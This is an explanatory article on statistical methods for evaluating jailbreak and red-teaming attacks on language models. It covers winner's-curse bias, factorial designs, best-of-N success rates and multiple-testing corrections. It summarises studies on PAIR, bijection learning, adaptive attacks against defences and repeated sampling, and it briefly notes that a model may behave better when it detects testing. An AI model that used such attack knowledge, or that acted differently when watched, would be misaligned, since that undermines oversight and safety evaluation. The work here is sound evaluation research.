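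Course notes from Reed College give the economist Lovell's rough correction for this kind of search. If an analyst picks the best *k* of *c* unrelated predictors and tests them at level α, the true significance level is about 1 − (1 − α)<sup>*c*/*k*</sup>. For example, picking the best two of six predictors and testing them at a nominal 5% gives a true level of about 14%. But the rule assumes that the analyst estimates every predictor from the same data, whereas each cell of an attack search has its own runs and its own random error.

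An exact correction is possible if the analyst can state precisely how the data led to the choice. Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures*, calculate each p-value only among data sets that would have led the procedure to make the same selections. They illustrate the method with eight predictors measured in 67 prostate cancer patients. The first four predictors to enter the model were all significant in ordinary tests, but only two of them were significant in the corrected tests. The third predictor's p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.184.

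This method is hard to apply to a typical red-teaming study. It assumes normally distributed errors, which is a poor approximation for a handful of successes in 20 runs, and it requires the selection rule to be written as exact inequalities. A researcher who dropped a factor because the transcripts looked unpromising, or who added a seventh factor after a disappointing round, cannot write down such a rule afterwards. Six factors can be added in 720 orders, and the results along the way determine which of the 63 non-baseline settings the researcher runs.

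A cruder correction treats all 21 comparisons as one family. This limits the chance that any cell falsely beats the baseline, provided every cell has fresh runs and the researcher would never have made more than 21 comparisons. It does not correct the winning cell's inflated success rate.

It may be easier to evaluate the search as a whole. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the winning candidate's score from the performance expected on fresh data if the same search were rerun with the same budget. In the invented example, the winner scored 40%, but the search produces attacks that succeed 20% of the time on fresh data. The paper's method does not correct for the search itself. The researcher ends the search, freezes a shortlist of candidates and evaluates them on separate items, and the statistical guarantees are conditional on that shortlist.

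### When language models do the searching

Language models can now run such searches themselves. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how often a model's search produces a false positive. The experiment is about data analysis, not attacks, but it is unusually good at isolating the effect of searching.

They took records from real databases, such as customers' purchases, and assigned an imaginary treatment at random, so its true effect was zero. A language model had ten rounds to choose which background variables the analysis should adjust for. After each round it saw the estimated effect and the p-value. At the end it had to tell a product team whether the treatment had a significant effect. Eleven models each analysed 240 such experiments under two conditions:

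- **Complete data.** The model ran every analysis on the whole data set and chose which one to report. False positives ranged from 9.6% to 12.5% across the models, and were 11.1% overall.
- **Analysis fixed first.** The data arrived in ten batches, and the model had to fix its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's results. False positives ranged from 5.4% to 7.9%, and were 6.8% overall.

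The models' first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, gave false positives 7.5% of the time. Searching on complete data raised the rate by about half from that baseline, which was already above the ideal 5%. When He and colleagues reran the analyses proposed under the batch rule on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The analyses were the same, so the protection came from choosing each one before its data arrived.

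Ten independent tests would have given at least one false positive 40% of the time. The rate here was much lower, partly because all ten analyses used the same data, so their results tended to agree. An attack search collects new runs for every cell, so false positives have more chances to occur.

The batch rule doesn't directly apply to a forward search either. He et al. could average the results from all ten batches because every analysis estimated the same treatment effect. In a forward search, each setting has its own success rate, so averaging over the rounds would mix different attacks. The researcher still has to rerun the final setting.

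### Interactions and the effects of single factors

Suppose A and B do nothing alone but together raise the success rate from 20% to 60%. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. In the first round, A and B have no more effect than the other four factors, so a search without noise would stop there. With 20 runs per cell, the first round retains A or B by luck in about 27% of searches, and the second round tests the pair without other factors only in those searches. A forward search also never removes a factor, so if D helps alone but weakens a factor added later, the search cannot find the better setting without D.

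Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, writes that the most important effects in computer systems research are usually interactions between a method and its operating conditions. He advises researchers to fix the list of conditions before seeing results and to report all of them, including any where the method does not help.

Forward search also doesn't give a clean estimate of a single factor's effect. In the example, C added nothing to the baseline (4 successes against 4) and 5 percentage points when added to D (8 against 7). Each estimate compares two cells of 20 runs, and the search kept C because the second estimate was high. For most factors, the researcher would have several such comparisons, each with a different set of other factors switched on by chance in earlier rounds.

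A factorial design avoids this by pooling cells, as Zhu and colleagues did with their 48 settings. In the full design with six factors, each factor is on in 32 cells and off in the other 32, and every combination of the other five factors appears once in each half. Comparing the halves gives the factor's average effect over those combinations. In the example with the interacting pair, A's average effect is 20 points, because A adds 40 points when B is on and none when B is off.

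A fractional factorial design runs a balanced subset of the combinations. With six factors, 16 cells can be enough. The researcher runs all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, switches E on whenever an odd number of A, B and C are on, and switches F on whenever an odd number of B, C and D are on. Each factor is still on in half the cells, but some interactions can't be told apart. For example, the interaction between A and B produces the same pattern across the 16 cells as the interaction between C and E.

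The table compares these designs and one-factor-at-a-time testing at 20 runs per cell. The standard error is the typical random error of one factor's estimated effect, assuming independent runs and a success rate near 20% in every cell.

| Design | Cells | Runs | Runs compared for one factor | Standard error | Interactions between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 7 | 140 | 20 against 20 | 12.6 points | None |
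| Full forward search | 22 | 440 | 20 against 20 | 12.6 points, before selection | A few, depending on the path |
| Quarter of the factorial | 16 | 320 | 160 against 160 | 4.5 points | Only in groups |
| Half of the factorial | 32 | 640 | 320 against 320 | 3.2 points | All, if four-way and higher interactions are negligible |
| Full factorial | 64 | 1,280 | 640 against 640 | 2.2 points | All |

The 16-cell design uses fewer runs than a full forward search and estimates each factor's effect almost three times as precisely. It is clearly the better choice for supporting a claim that some factor makes attacks more successful. One-factor-at-a-time testing takes few runs, but it measures each factor's effect only when all the others are off.

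Forward search is more attractive for finding a strong attack, because it concentrates runs on combinations that already look promising, and the 16-cell design may not include the strongest one. The winner's curse also applies to the top cell of a factorial design. If no factor had any effect, the best of the 63 non-baseline cells would still score about 43% on average.

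## If attackers use their best method, why not simply report the best setting?

A forward search or a large sweep is a reasonable way to find a strong attack, and in security the strongest attack is often the one that matters. A defender has to stop every method an attacker might try, because the attacker needs only one to work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, calls this the attacker-defender asymmetry. A red team that reports its average setting describes an attacker who picks methods at random, which few attackers do.

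### The case for the strongest attack

Weak attacks make defences look better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against malicious instructions hidden in an agent's inputs. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, used a lot of computing power, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12. For two of the defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, while an adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The winner's curse cannot produce a gap that large, and the team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

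NIST draws a similar lesson from its experiments on agent hijacking. It says that evaluations need to be adaptive, because a system that resists known attacks may have other weaknesses, and that testing attacks over several attempts may give more realistic results.

A single success can also settle whether a model is capable of a harmful output, which thousands of failures cannot do. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model can produce some harmful output under some method of elicitation with the hypothesis that it cannot. If a procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds in favour of "it can" by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. Finding no successes hardly changes the odds, however many prompts the tester sends, because a very rare output would probably not appear even if the model were capable of it.

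The same success is much weaker evidence of how often the model fails, and it can even be reassuring. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and a tester gets one harmful response from 520 prompts. By Kaur's formula, this result is almost seven times as likely at the lower rate, because a rate of 1% would have produced about five harmful responses.

### Where the argument stops

The worst-case argument supports the claim that an attack can work, and Nasr and colleagues mostly keep to that claim. They chose the attack they expected to do best against each defence, and they warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences. They also say they did not set out to study how hard each defence is to break.

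Red-teaming papers often make three further claims about the best setting: that a particular factor made it strong, that it will achieve the same success rate again, and that it beats some other attack. Ranking first in a sweep does not establish any of these, because the top-ranked setting may differ from the baseline in several factors at once and may have benefited from luck or judge error.

Published success rates often fail to replicate. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns attack papers into working code. For the six attacks with the largest shortfalls, its first versions scored an average of 16.2 points below the published rates, and a more careful second pass reduced the gap to 7.6 points. The paper attributes most of the shortfall to implementation details. Some of the improvement may be chance, though, because attacks picked for their large shortfalls would tend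 to do better on a second run anyway.

*The Great Pretender* tests a narrower kind of recurrence by counting an attack as successful only if the judge calls the response harmful ten times in a row. This rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop vanished when the judge's randomness was switched off, so it came from the judge giving different verdicts on the same response. The paper claims that single-verdict rates are biased upward, but the drop doesn't show this, because the stricter rule would lower the rate even if single-verdict rates were unbiased. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time passes ten verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. The test set also had only ten prompts.

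### Four different success rates

People use "the best an attacker can do" to mean several different quantities, which causes much of the confusion about it. For a single goal, let *p*<sub>*s*</sub> be the probability that one run under setting *s* succeeds. Averaging each of the following over all goals gives a different attack success rate.

| Quantity | Value for one goal | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
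| Rate of one fixed setting | *p*<sub>*s*</sub> | Success in a single run under that setting |
| Mean over settings | Average of *p*<sub>*s*</sub> over the *m* settings | Success in a single run under a setting drawn at random |
| Success within *k* tries | 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>*s*</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> | At least one success in *k* independent runs under one setting |
| Union over settings | 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*m*</sub>) | At least one success when every setting gets one independent run |

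If all the settings are equally good, the union over *m* settings is the same as success within *m* tries with any one of them, so a union can be large even if the settings do not differ. In the invented sweep, the twelve useless variants each succeed 20% of the time. Suppose all goals are equally hard and the researcher runs each variant once on every goal. The union is then 1 − 0.8<sup>12</sup> = 93%, and twelve tries with any one variant would also give 93%.

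The result changes if the goals differ in how easily they are attacked. Suppose the attack always works on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest. A single run still succeeds 20% of the time, but the union and the rate within twelve tries are now also 20%. How much an attacker gains from trying again depends on how success is spread over the goals, which a single-try rate doesn't show.

This is also why the ranking of two attacks can change as the number of tries grows. With one try per goal, an attack that always succeeds on the same 20% of goals beats one that has a 5% chance on every goal. The second attack's expected success rate rises to 23% after five tries, which puts it ahead, and to 54% after fifteen. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a change on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, where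 an attack that makes small random changes to the request started behind a more elaborate one and had overtaken it by 15 tries.

Feng and colleagues also show how to estimate success within many tries from fewer. They assume that each goal has its own fixed success probability and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of unbroken goals then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of tries. If ASR<sub>*n*</sub> is the share of goals broken within *n* tries, the estimate for a larger number *N* is

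$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here α is one of the two parameters of the beta distribution, estimated from the successes on each goal. A low α means that many goals have a success probability near zero, so the share of goals achieved rises slowly with more tries. For example, if the attack succeeds on 60% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4, it should succeed on about 84% within 1,000. In their tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on data from 100 were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The estimate applies only to the attack, model, judge and list of goals that produced the data, and the prediction includes any false positives from the judge.

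### 89% against 31%

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixes two of these quantities. Huang and colleagues had proposed an attack that keeps the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings, such as how randomly it chooses words. They reported a success rate of 89% against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established attack that optimises a string of characters added to the request.

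The new attack used 49 generation settings and sampled eight responses under each, for 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. The established attack ran 500 optimisation steps and then produced a single response. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The 89% and the 31% therefore measure different things, and a significance test would only have confirmed that the two numbers differ. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also have tested 392 of the character strings that the established attack produced during optimisation.

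They then separated the effect of the generation settings from the effect of trying again. They drew 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings, using two sizes of Llama 2. The single-response success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting, changing only at the highest temperatures, where the model's word choice is most random. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. More randomness lowered the success probability for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a small probability is often enough with 49 tries. So the generation settings, which the original study credited with the gain, had little effect on a single response but mattered in combination with repeated sampling.

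Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 tries per goal, with a baseline that got one try. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best jailbreak scored 88%, most of the others scored below 60%, and the baseline scored 31%. In a later experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests unchanged, with no jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each at a high temperature, and got 83%. Their judge was not identical to the original one, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. But most of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over the baseline could come from the extra tries.

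The 83% does not mean that the model would help with 83% of dangerous requests, because judge errors add up over fifty responses and many of the 160 requests were mild. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the relevant company policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect when they sent unmodified requests to Llama 2. According to their three judges, the success rate was 0% with one response per request and between 50% and 100% with 100 responses.

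They also reversed the order of two real attacks by changing how many responses each was allowed per goal. On the open-weight model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses, and one that wraps the request in fiction scored 32% with one. When each was allowed up to five, rephrasing fell to 16% and fiction rose to 66%. The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal, since the rephrasing attack also went from five separate starting points to one. They tested only 50 goals and did not repeat the runs.

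Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified request with the same number of responses and the same generation settings as the attack, alongside the usual single-try baseline. This takes little extra work and rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for a high success rate. Effort can still differ when the number of responses is equal, because some attacks also call other models or need heavy computation to prepare each prompt.

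### Best, mean and union

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that a paper on an attack with adjustable settings should report results for every setting tested. They tested two such attacks on 100 harmful requests. In the first, called PAIR, a second language model keeps revising the request. They combined three instruction templates for that model with one, two or three rounds of revision, for nine settings. The other attack, bijection learning, uses examples to teach the model a substitute alphabet and then writes the request in it. Its 36 settings differ in how many letters stay unchanged and how many examples the model sees.

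Two measures have been proposed to accompany the best success rate. Variant sensitivity is the gap between the best and mean rates, divided by the best rate. It is 0 if all settings do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of goals for which at least one setting succeeds.

| Attack and target model | Settings | Best | Mean | Variant sensitivity | Union |
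|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The gap between the best setting and the mean reflects both real differences and luck. With 100 requests per cell, luck explains little of the largest gap. If all 36 bijection settings had a true rate of 16% on Mistral-7B, the best of them would score about 24% on average, far below the observed 81%. Luck matters more for the choice between PAIR's templates. After three rounds on Mistral-7B, they scored 53%, 55% and 69%, and three templates with the same true rate of 59% would produce a top score of about 63% on average. The same template also came first on Qwen3-0.6B,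 which makes a real advantage more likely, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

A worse problem with the mean is that it depends on which settings the researcher included. Bijection learning scored 81% on Mistral-7B under a setting that leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was not in code at all. The six settings of this kind averaged 66%, while the 30 that changed letters averaged 6%, with a best of 28%. Dropping the three rows of the grid with the most altered letters would raise the overall mean from 16% to 28% and lower the variant sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.65 without changing the attack. A researcher could also make any attack look more sensitive by adding settings that obviously fail.

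The unchanged alphabet also did best on the other two models. A paper that reported only the best setting would credit bijection learning with 81%, even though the feature it is named for made the attack weaker. Readers can see this in the full grid, so the case for publishing it is stronger than the case for publishing either summary measure. Testing the plain requests without teaching examples would show how much of the 81% comes from the attack.

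Union coverage is more useful to a defender because it describes an attacker who can try several settings. Maple and colleagues also read it as evidence that different settings break different goals, but their data support this less well. If the three PAIR templates succeeded independently after three rounds on Mistral-7B, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31 = 93% of equally hard goals. The observed union was lower, at 88%, and it was also lower than independence would predict in the other five combinations of model and number of rounds.

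Three tries with the strongest template might have done just as well. If each try had a 69% chance of breaking any given goal, three tries would break 97% of the goals, though fewer if some goals are much harder than others. Maple and colleagues ran each setting once per goal, so we can't tell how much of the union (the share of goals broken by at least one setting) comes from using different settings and how much from making more attempts. Running the strongest setting as many times as there are settings in the union would separate the two. For the same reason, a report of a 100% union over 36 settings needs to state the number of settings.

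Maple and colleagues address the objection that studies should report the best rate because it shows what an attacker can do. They agree that this rate is meaningful and want to supplement it, not replace it. Their main reply is that the best single setting can understate the threat, since an attacker may use several. This is true even if the settings are interchangeable. The best setting's rate can therefore overestimate how well that setting will do next time while underestimating what a persistent attacker will achieve.

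### Choosing the strongest settings on separate prompts

Researchers can search for strong attack settings without inflating a benchmark's results if they select the settings on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. For each attack, they tried a range of documented configurations on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the configurations with the highest success rates. They then tested eight open-weight models on 264 other prompts. Choosing the most successful configurations suits a benchmark of how well systems withstand known attacks, because a badly configured attack would make every system look more robust than it is.

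Luck on the development prompts does not carry over to the 264 others, so the published rates are free of most of the winner's curse. They may instead understate what the strongest available attack can do, because the configuration that did best on only 15 development prompts may not be the strongest. One tested model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, was also used to select the configuration, and the MLCommons team acknowledges that this may exaggerate how much the attacks weakened it.

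The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% without an attack to an average of 18.7% across eleven attacks, each in a configuration chosen for its strength. That average is therefore neither the rate for a typical configuration nor the worst case. An attacker who could try all eleven on the same goal could succeed more often. Averages by attack category ranged from 12.0% to 35.7%.

Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not attacked. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests, and the team could not tell which. Either way, the configuration that worked best on the three models used to select it did not necessarily work well on others.

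The absolute rates also need caution because the automated judge's error rate on the benchmark is unknown. On a sample of responses labelled by people, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. If it did the same throughout the benchmark, it would have flagged more than a third of all responses, but it flagged only 18.7%, so its error rate there must be different.

### Success rates on safe models

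Even a success rate that recurs exactly may say little about whether a model is safe. Kaur argues that the evidence in a test depends on how well it separates unsafe models from safe ones. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a procedure elicits harm from a model with elevated risk, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the probability that it does so from a model with acceptable risk. If the procedure fails *n* times in independent repetitions, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

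$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

In one of Kaur's invented examples, *q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9 and *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.1, so a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth. A passive benchmark that elicits harm from 0.1% of prompts on an unsafe model, and half as often on a safe one, would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to cut the odds as much. If *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.85 instead, the attack has the same success rate on unsafe models, but a failure cuts the odds by only a third. If both are 0.9, the result is not evidence either way. An attack success rate measured on one model cannot distinguish these cases.

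The argument also applies to successes, where the factor for a single campaign is *q*<sub>1</sub>/*q*<sub>0</sub>. This is a problem for a red team that keeps trying until something works. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful response on 1% of tries and a safer one on 0.1%, with each try independent.

| Tries | Unsafe model breaks | Safer model breaks | A success multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by | A failure divides them by |
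|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 1.01 |
| 90 | 60% | 8.6% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 | about 8,500 |

With a thousand tries, an attacker will probably break both models, so a success barely helps to tell them apart, though a failure would be very strong evidence of safety. Searching hard for the best attack therefore makes most sense for testing a claim that a system is robust, as with the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. It is a poor way to show that one model is less safe than another, unless both face the same search and the report gives the number of tries it took to break each one.

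Kaur's proposal is hard to carry out. Measuring *q*<sub>1</sub> requires a reference model already known to have the dangerous capability, and almost no laboratory reports a rate for such a model. Measuring *q*<sub>0</sub> requires a model known to be acceptable, which may be even harder to find. A model that notices it is being tested could also behave better than the reference did, which would make a failed attack weaker evidence than the formula implies.

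## Which comparisons count as planned, and how should the rest be corrected?

How to interpret the p-value from a comparison of two attack settings depends on when the researcher chose to make that comparison. A planned comparison is one the researcher fixed before seeing the data. Any comparison chosen afterwards is post hoc, even if there was a good reason to choose it.

### One test can stand for many

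Suppose the researcher in the invented sweep looks at the thirteen counts and tests only the top variant against the baseline. The researcher can honestly report running a single test. With 20 runs per cell, the standard large-sample test still shows the useless variant beating the baseline at p < 0.05 in about 14% of sweeps, compared with 2.5% for a variant picked beforehand. The rate is higher because the researcher chose the variant after seeing the counts, and would have tested a different one if it had come out on top.

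Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways of arriving at a test. The researcher may have only one test to run, choose one of several in advance, run a single test suggested by the data, or run many and report the best. They suspect that much published work uses a single test suggested by the data, although the researchers believe they chose it in advance and deny running many and reporting the best. They write a test chosen in advance as *T*(*y*; φ), where *y* is the data and φ the analyst's choices, and a test suggested by the data as *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), because the choices depend on *y*.

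A red-teaming study can often test the same idea in many ways. A researcher might expect longer conversations to make attacks more successful. With two judges, three possible cut-offs for "long", and five ways to group the goals (each of four categories alone, or all together), there are 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 possible tests of that idea. If the effect appears only for fraud requests scored by one judge, the researcher will think of a plausible explanation and may run no other test.

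Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for tests they never ran, because a p-value is a statement about data that did not occur and so depends on how the researcher would have analysed them. They add that the problem is small when real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is precise.

Choosing by outcome can also create an effect directly. *TACET* (Abuah, 2026) describes a programming language for data analysis that records whether the analyst looked at outcomes when selecting a sample. An analyst can select "requests about fraud" from the list of goals alone, but selecting "requests on which the baseline failed" requires looking at outcomes. The baseline's success rate on that second subgroup is zero by construction, so a fresh run of a useless variant, or of the baseline itself, will look like an improvement.

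Planning comparisons in advance removes hidden tests, but a researcher who plans twelve and reports whichever succeed still has twelve chances of a false positive.

### What belongs in a family

Every correction applies to a family of tests, and which tests belong in it should depend on the claim. In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) groups tests into one family if a single significant result among them would be enough to support the claim. For example, the claim that at least one of twelve variants beats the baseline has a family of twelve tests. If the study also planned a separate claim that adding turns beats the baseline, that test forms its own family.

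The choice of which tests to correct together can decide whether a result is significant. Suppose a study tests twelve attack variants on four models, and one variant has a p-value of 0.003 on one model. Bonferroni's correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so this result is significant if the researcher counts only the twelve tests on that model (threshold 0.0042) but not if they count all 48 (threshold 0.0010). *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes* objects that a variable can be significant among five tests but not among twenty, even though its own data are the same. This objection is somewhat weaker when the researcher states the claim explicitly, because "some variant works on this model" and "some variant works on some model" are different claims. But a researcher who settles on the first claim after seeing which model gave the low p-value has chosen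 the set of tests to fit the result.

Published tables may imply more claims than anyone counts. Abuah notes that a leaderboard of 134 software agents implies 8,911 claims that one agent beats another.

Researchers can also abuse a family by padding it with extra tests. A company that wants a defence's side effects to look insignificant can add dozens of irrelevant tests, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold for the one that matters. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, explained below, padding can instead make a result significant. A p-value of 0.035 fails as the smallest of five, where the threshold is 0.01. If the researcher adds fifteen attacks already known to work, all with tiny p-values, it becomes the sixteenth smallest of twenty and passes, because the threshold is now 0.04. Fixing the family along with the list of comparisons, before the data arrive, prevents both abuses.

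### Three corrections on the same five p-values

Suppose five planned comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.20. Without correction, four are significant at 0.05. The table shows the threshold for each p-value under three procedures.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
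| 3 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The **Bonferroni** correction compares every p-value with α/*m*, here 0.05/5 = 0.01, and two of the five fall below it. The probability of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the tests' individual false-positive probabilities, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other.

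**Holm's procedure** compares the smallest p-value with α/*m*, the next smallest with α/(*m* − 1), then α/(*m* − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here 0.001, 0.008 and 0.012 pass but 0.030 exceeds 0.025, so three results are significant.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's, even though its thresholds get looser. Holm (1979) proves this in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*. Suppose *k* of the null hypotheses are true. By Bonferroni's argument, the chance that any of their p-values is at or below α/*k* is at most α. If all of them are above α/*k*, the procedure cannot reject a true null hypothesis. When it reaches the first true one, at least *k* hypotheses remain, so the threshold is at most α/*k* and the p-value is above it.

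Holm's method never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni and sometimes finds more. In Holm's example of ten tests, four have no effect, two have a moderate effect and four have a very large effect. Bonferroni detects both moderate effects 44% of the time and Holm 57%. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method uniformly better and suggest reporting adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. For the five tests, the adjusted p-values are 0.005, 0.032, 0.036, 0.060 and 0.20. Bonferroni is still useful for confidence intervals, because Holm's method can't make them narrower.

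**Benjamini–Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank *i* with a threshold of *i*α/*m*. The largest p-value at or below its threshold is declared significant, along with every one ranked before it. Here the fourth p-value, 0.030, is below its threshold of 0.040, so four results are significant. A result can be significant even if its p-value exceeds its own threshold. For example, if the second and third p-values had been 0.021 and 0.025, the second would have exceeded its threshold of 0.020 but still been significant because the fourth was below its threshold.

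Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, show that this rate equals the family-wise rate when no effect is real and is smaller otherwise. The 5% is an average over many studies, so it doesn't guarantee the rate among these four results. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a researcher who wants a shortlist of settings to run again and can tolerate a few false positives. Krishnamachari recommends it as the default when a study runs many tests and reports which are significant.

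The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a certain way. Comparisons with a shared baseline usually meet the second condition if the researcher tests only for increases. For arbitrary dependence, Abuah points to an extension by Benjamini and Yekutieli, which for five tests divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28. That would leave three significant results.

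All three procedures need the complete set of p-values. A researcher who keeps thinking of new variants can instead use alpha-investing, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and a significant result restores some of it. The order of the tests matters. In one of Abuah's examples, two claims with p-values of 0.002 and 0.014 both succeed if the stronger is tested first, but only the stronger succeeds if it is tested second. On the leaderboard, Abuah tried two orders fixed without looking at the results, and neither supported any claim. Some random orders supported several hundred, so an analyst who chose the order after seeing the results could affect which claims succeeded.

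### Methods made for sweeps

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections work for any list of tests but don't account for what the tests have in common. Dunnett's test accounts for the baseline that all variants in a sweep share. It measures each variant's lead over the baseline in standard errors and compares it with the distribution of the largest lead expected if no variant had any effect, allowing for the correlation that the shared baseline creates. In Holm's example of nine treatments and one control, with four observations each, Dunnett's test requires a lead of 2.54 standard errors and Bonferroni requires 2.71, so the gain is modest. Dunnett's test also assumes normally distributed data with equal variances, and success counts from small cells meet these assumptions only roughly.

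Noise in the baseline affects every comparison, so it is worth giving the baseline more runs than each variant. If the researcher in the invented sweep uses 56 of the 260 runs for the baseline and 17 for each variant, instead of 20 for each, the standard error of every comparison falls by about 12%.

Scheffé's method is for patterns that the researcher notices only after seeing the results. Perhaps the six variants with a polite tone seem to do better than the six without. That comparison is a contrast, a weighted sum of the cells' success rates whose weights add up to zero. The data could have suggested any of infinitely many contrasts, and Scheffé's method covers them all at once. With *c* cells and large samples, a contrast must exceed

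$$\sqrt{\chi^2_{c-1,\,0.95}}$$

standard errors, where the quantity under the root is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with *c* − 1 degrees of freedom. For thirteen cells this comes to 4.59. At that price, hardly any difference between two cells of 20 runs would qualify. A contrast that pools cells has a better chance. With 120 runs on each side, a difference of about 24 percentage points would be enough.

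The third method shuffles the outcomes. The researcher records the largest lead of any variant over the baseline, then pools all 260 outcomes, reassigns them at random to the thirteen settings, and records the largest lead again. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share in which the largest lead is at least as large as the real one. Suppose the top variant succeeded 10 times, the baseline 4 times, and all thirteen settings together 52 times. An ordinary test comparing only the top variant and the baseline gives p ≈ 0.047, or half that if the test is one-sided. But the largest lead is six or more in about one shuffle in eight, so the top variant's lead is unremarkable.

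The permutation test doesn't assume normally distributed data, and it can preserve the structure of the experiment. If every setting faced the same goals, the researcher shuffles outcomes only within each goal, which preserves differences in difficulty between goals. If runs came from a few seeded searches, the researcher must shuffle whole searches rather than individual runs. The test requires data from every cell of the sweep, including those with unfavorable results. It doesn't extend easily to a forward search, because shuffled results would have led the search to settings that nobody ran.

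A small p-value from this test shows only that the settings are not all equally good. To identify several winners, the researcher can work in steps, setting aside the variants already declared significant and retesting the rest. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that, under a simple condition, any one-step method of controlling the family-wise error rate can be extended this way, as Holm's method extends Bonferroni's.

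The next table compares the methods for twelve variants and one baseline at the 5% level. The last column gives the approximate lead a single variant would need to reach significance with 20 runs per cell and a success rate near 20%.

| Method | What the researcher learns | Standard errors needed | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | Whether this variant differs from the baseline | 1.96 | 25 points |
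| Dunnett | Which variants differ from the baseline | 2.77 | 35 points |
| Bonferroni | Which comparisons on any fixed list hold up | 2.87 | 36 points |
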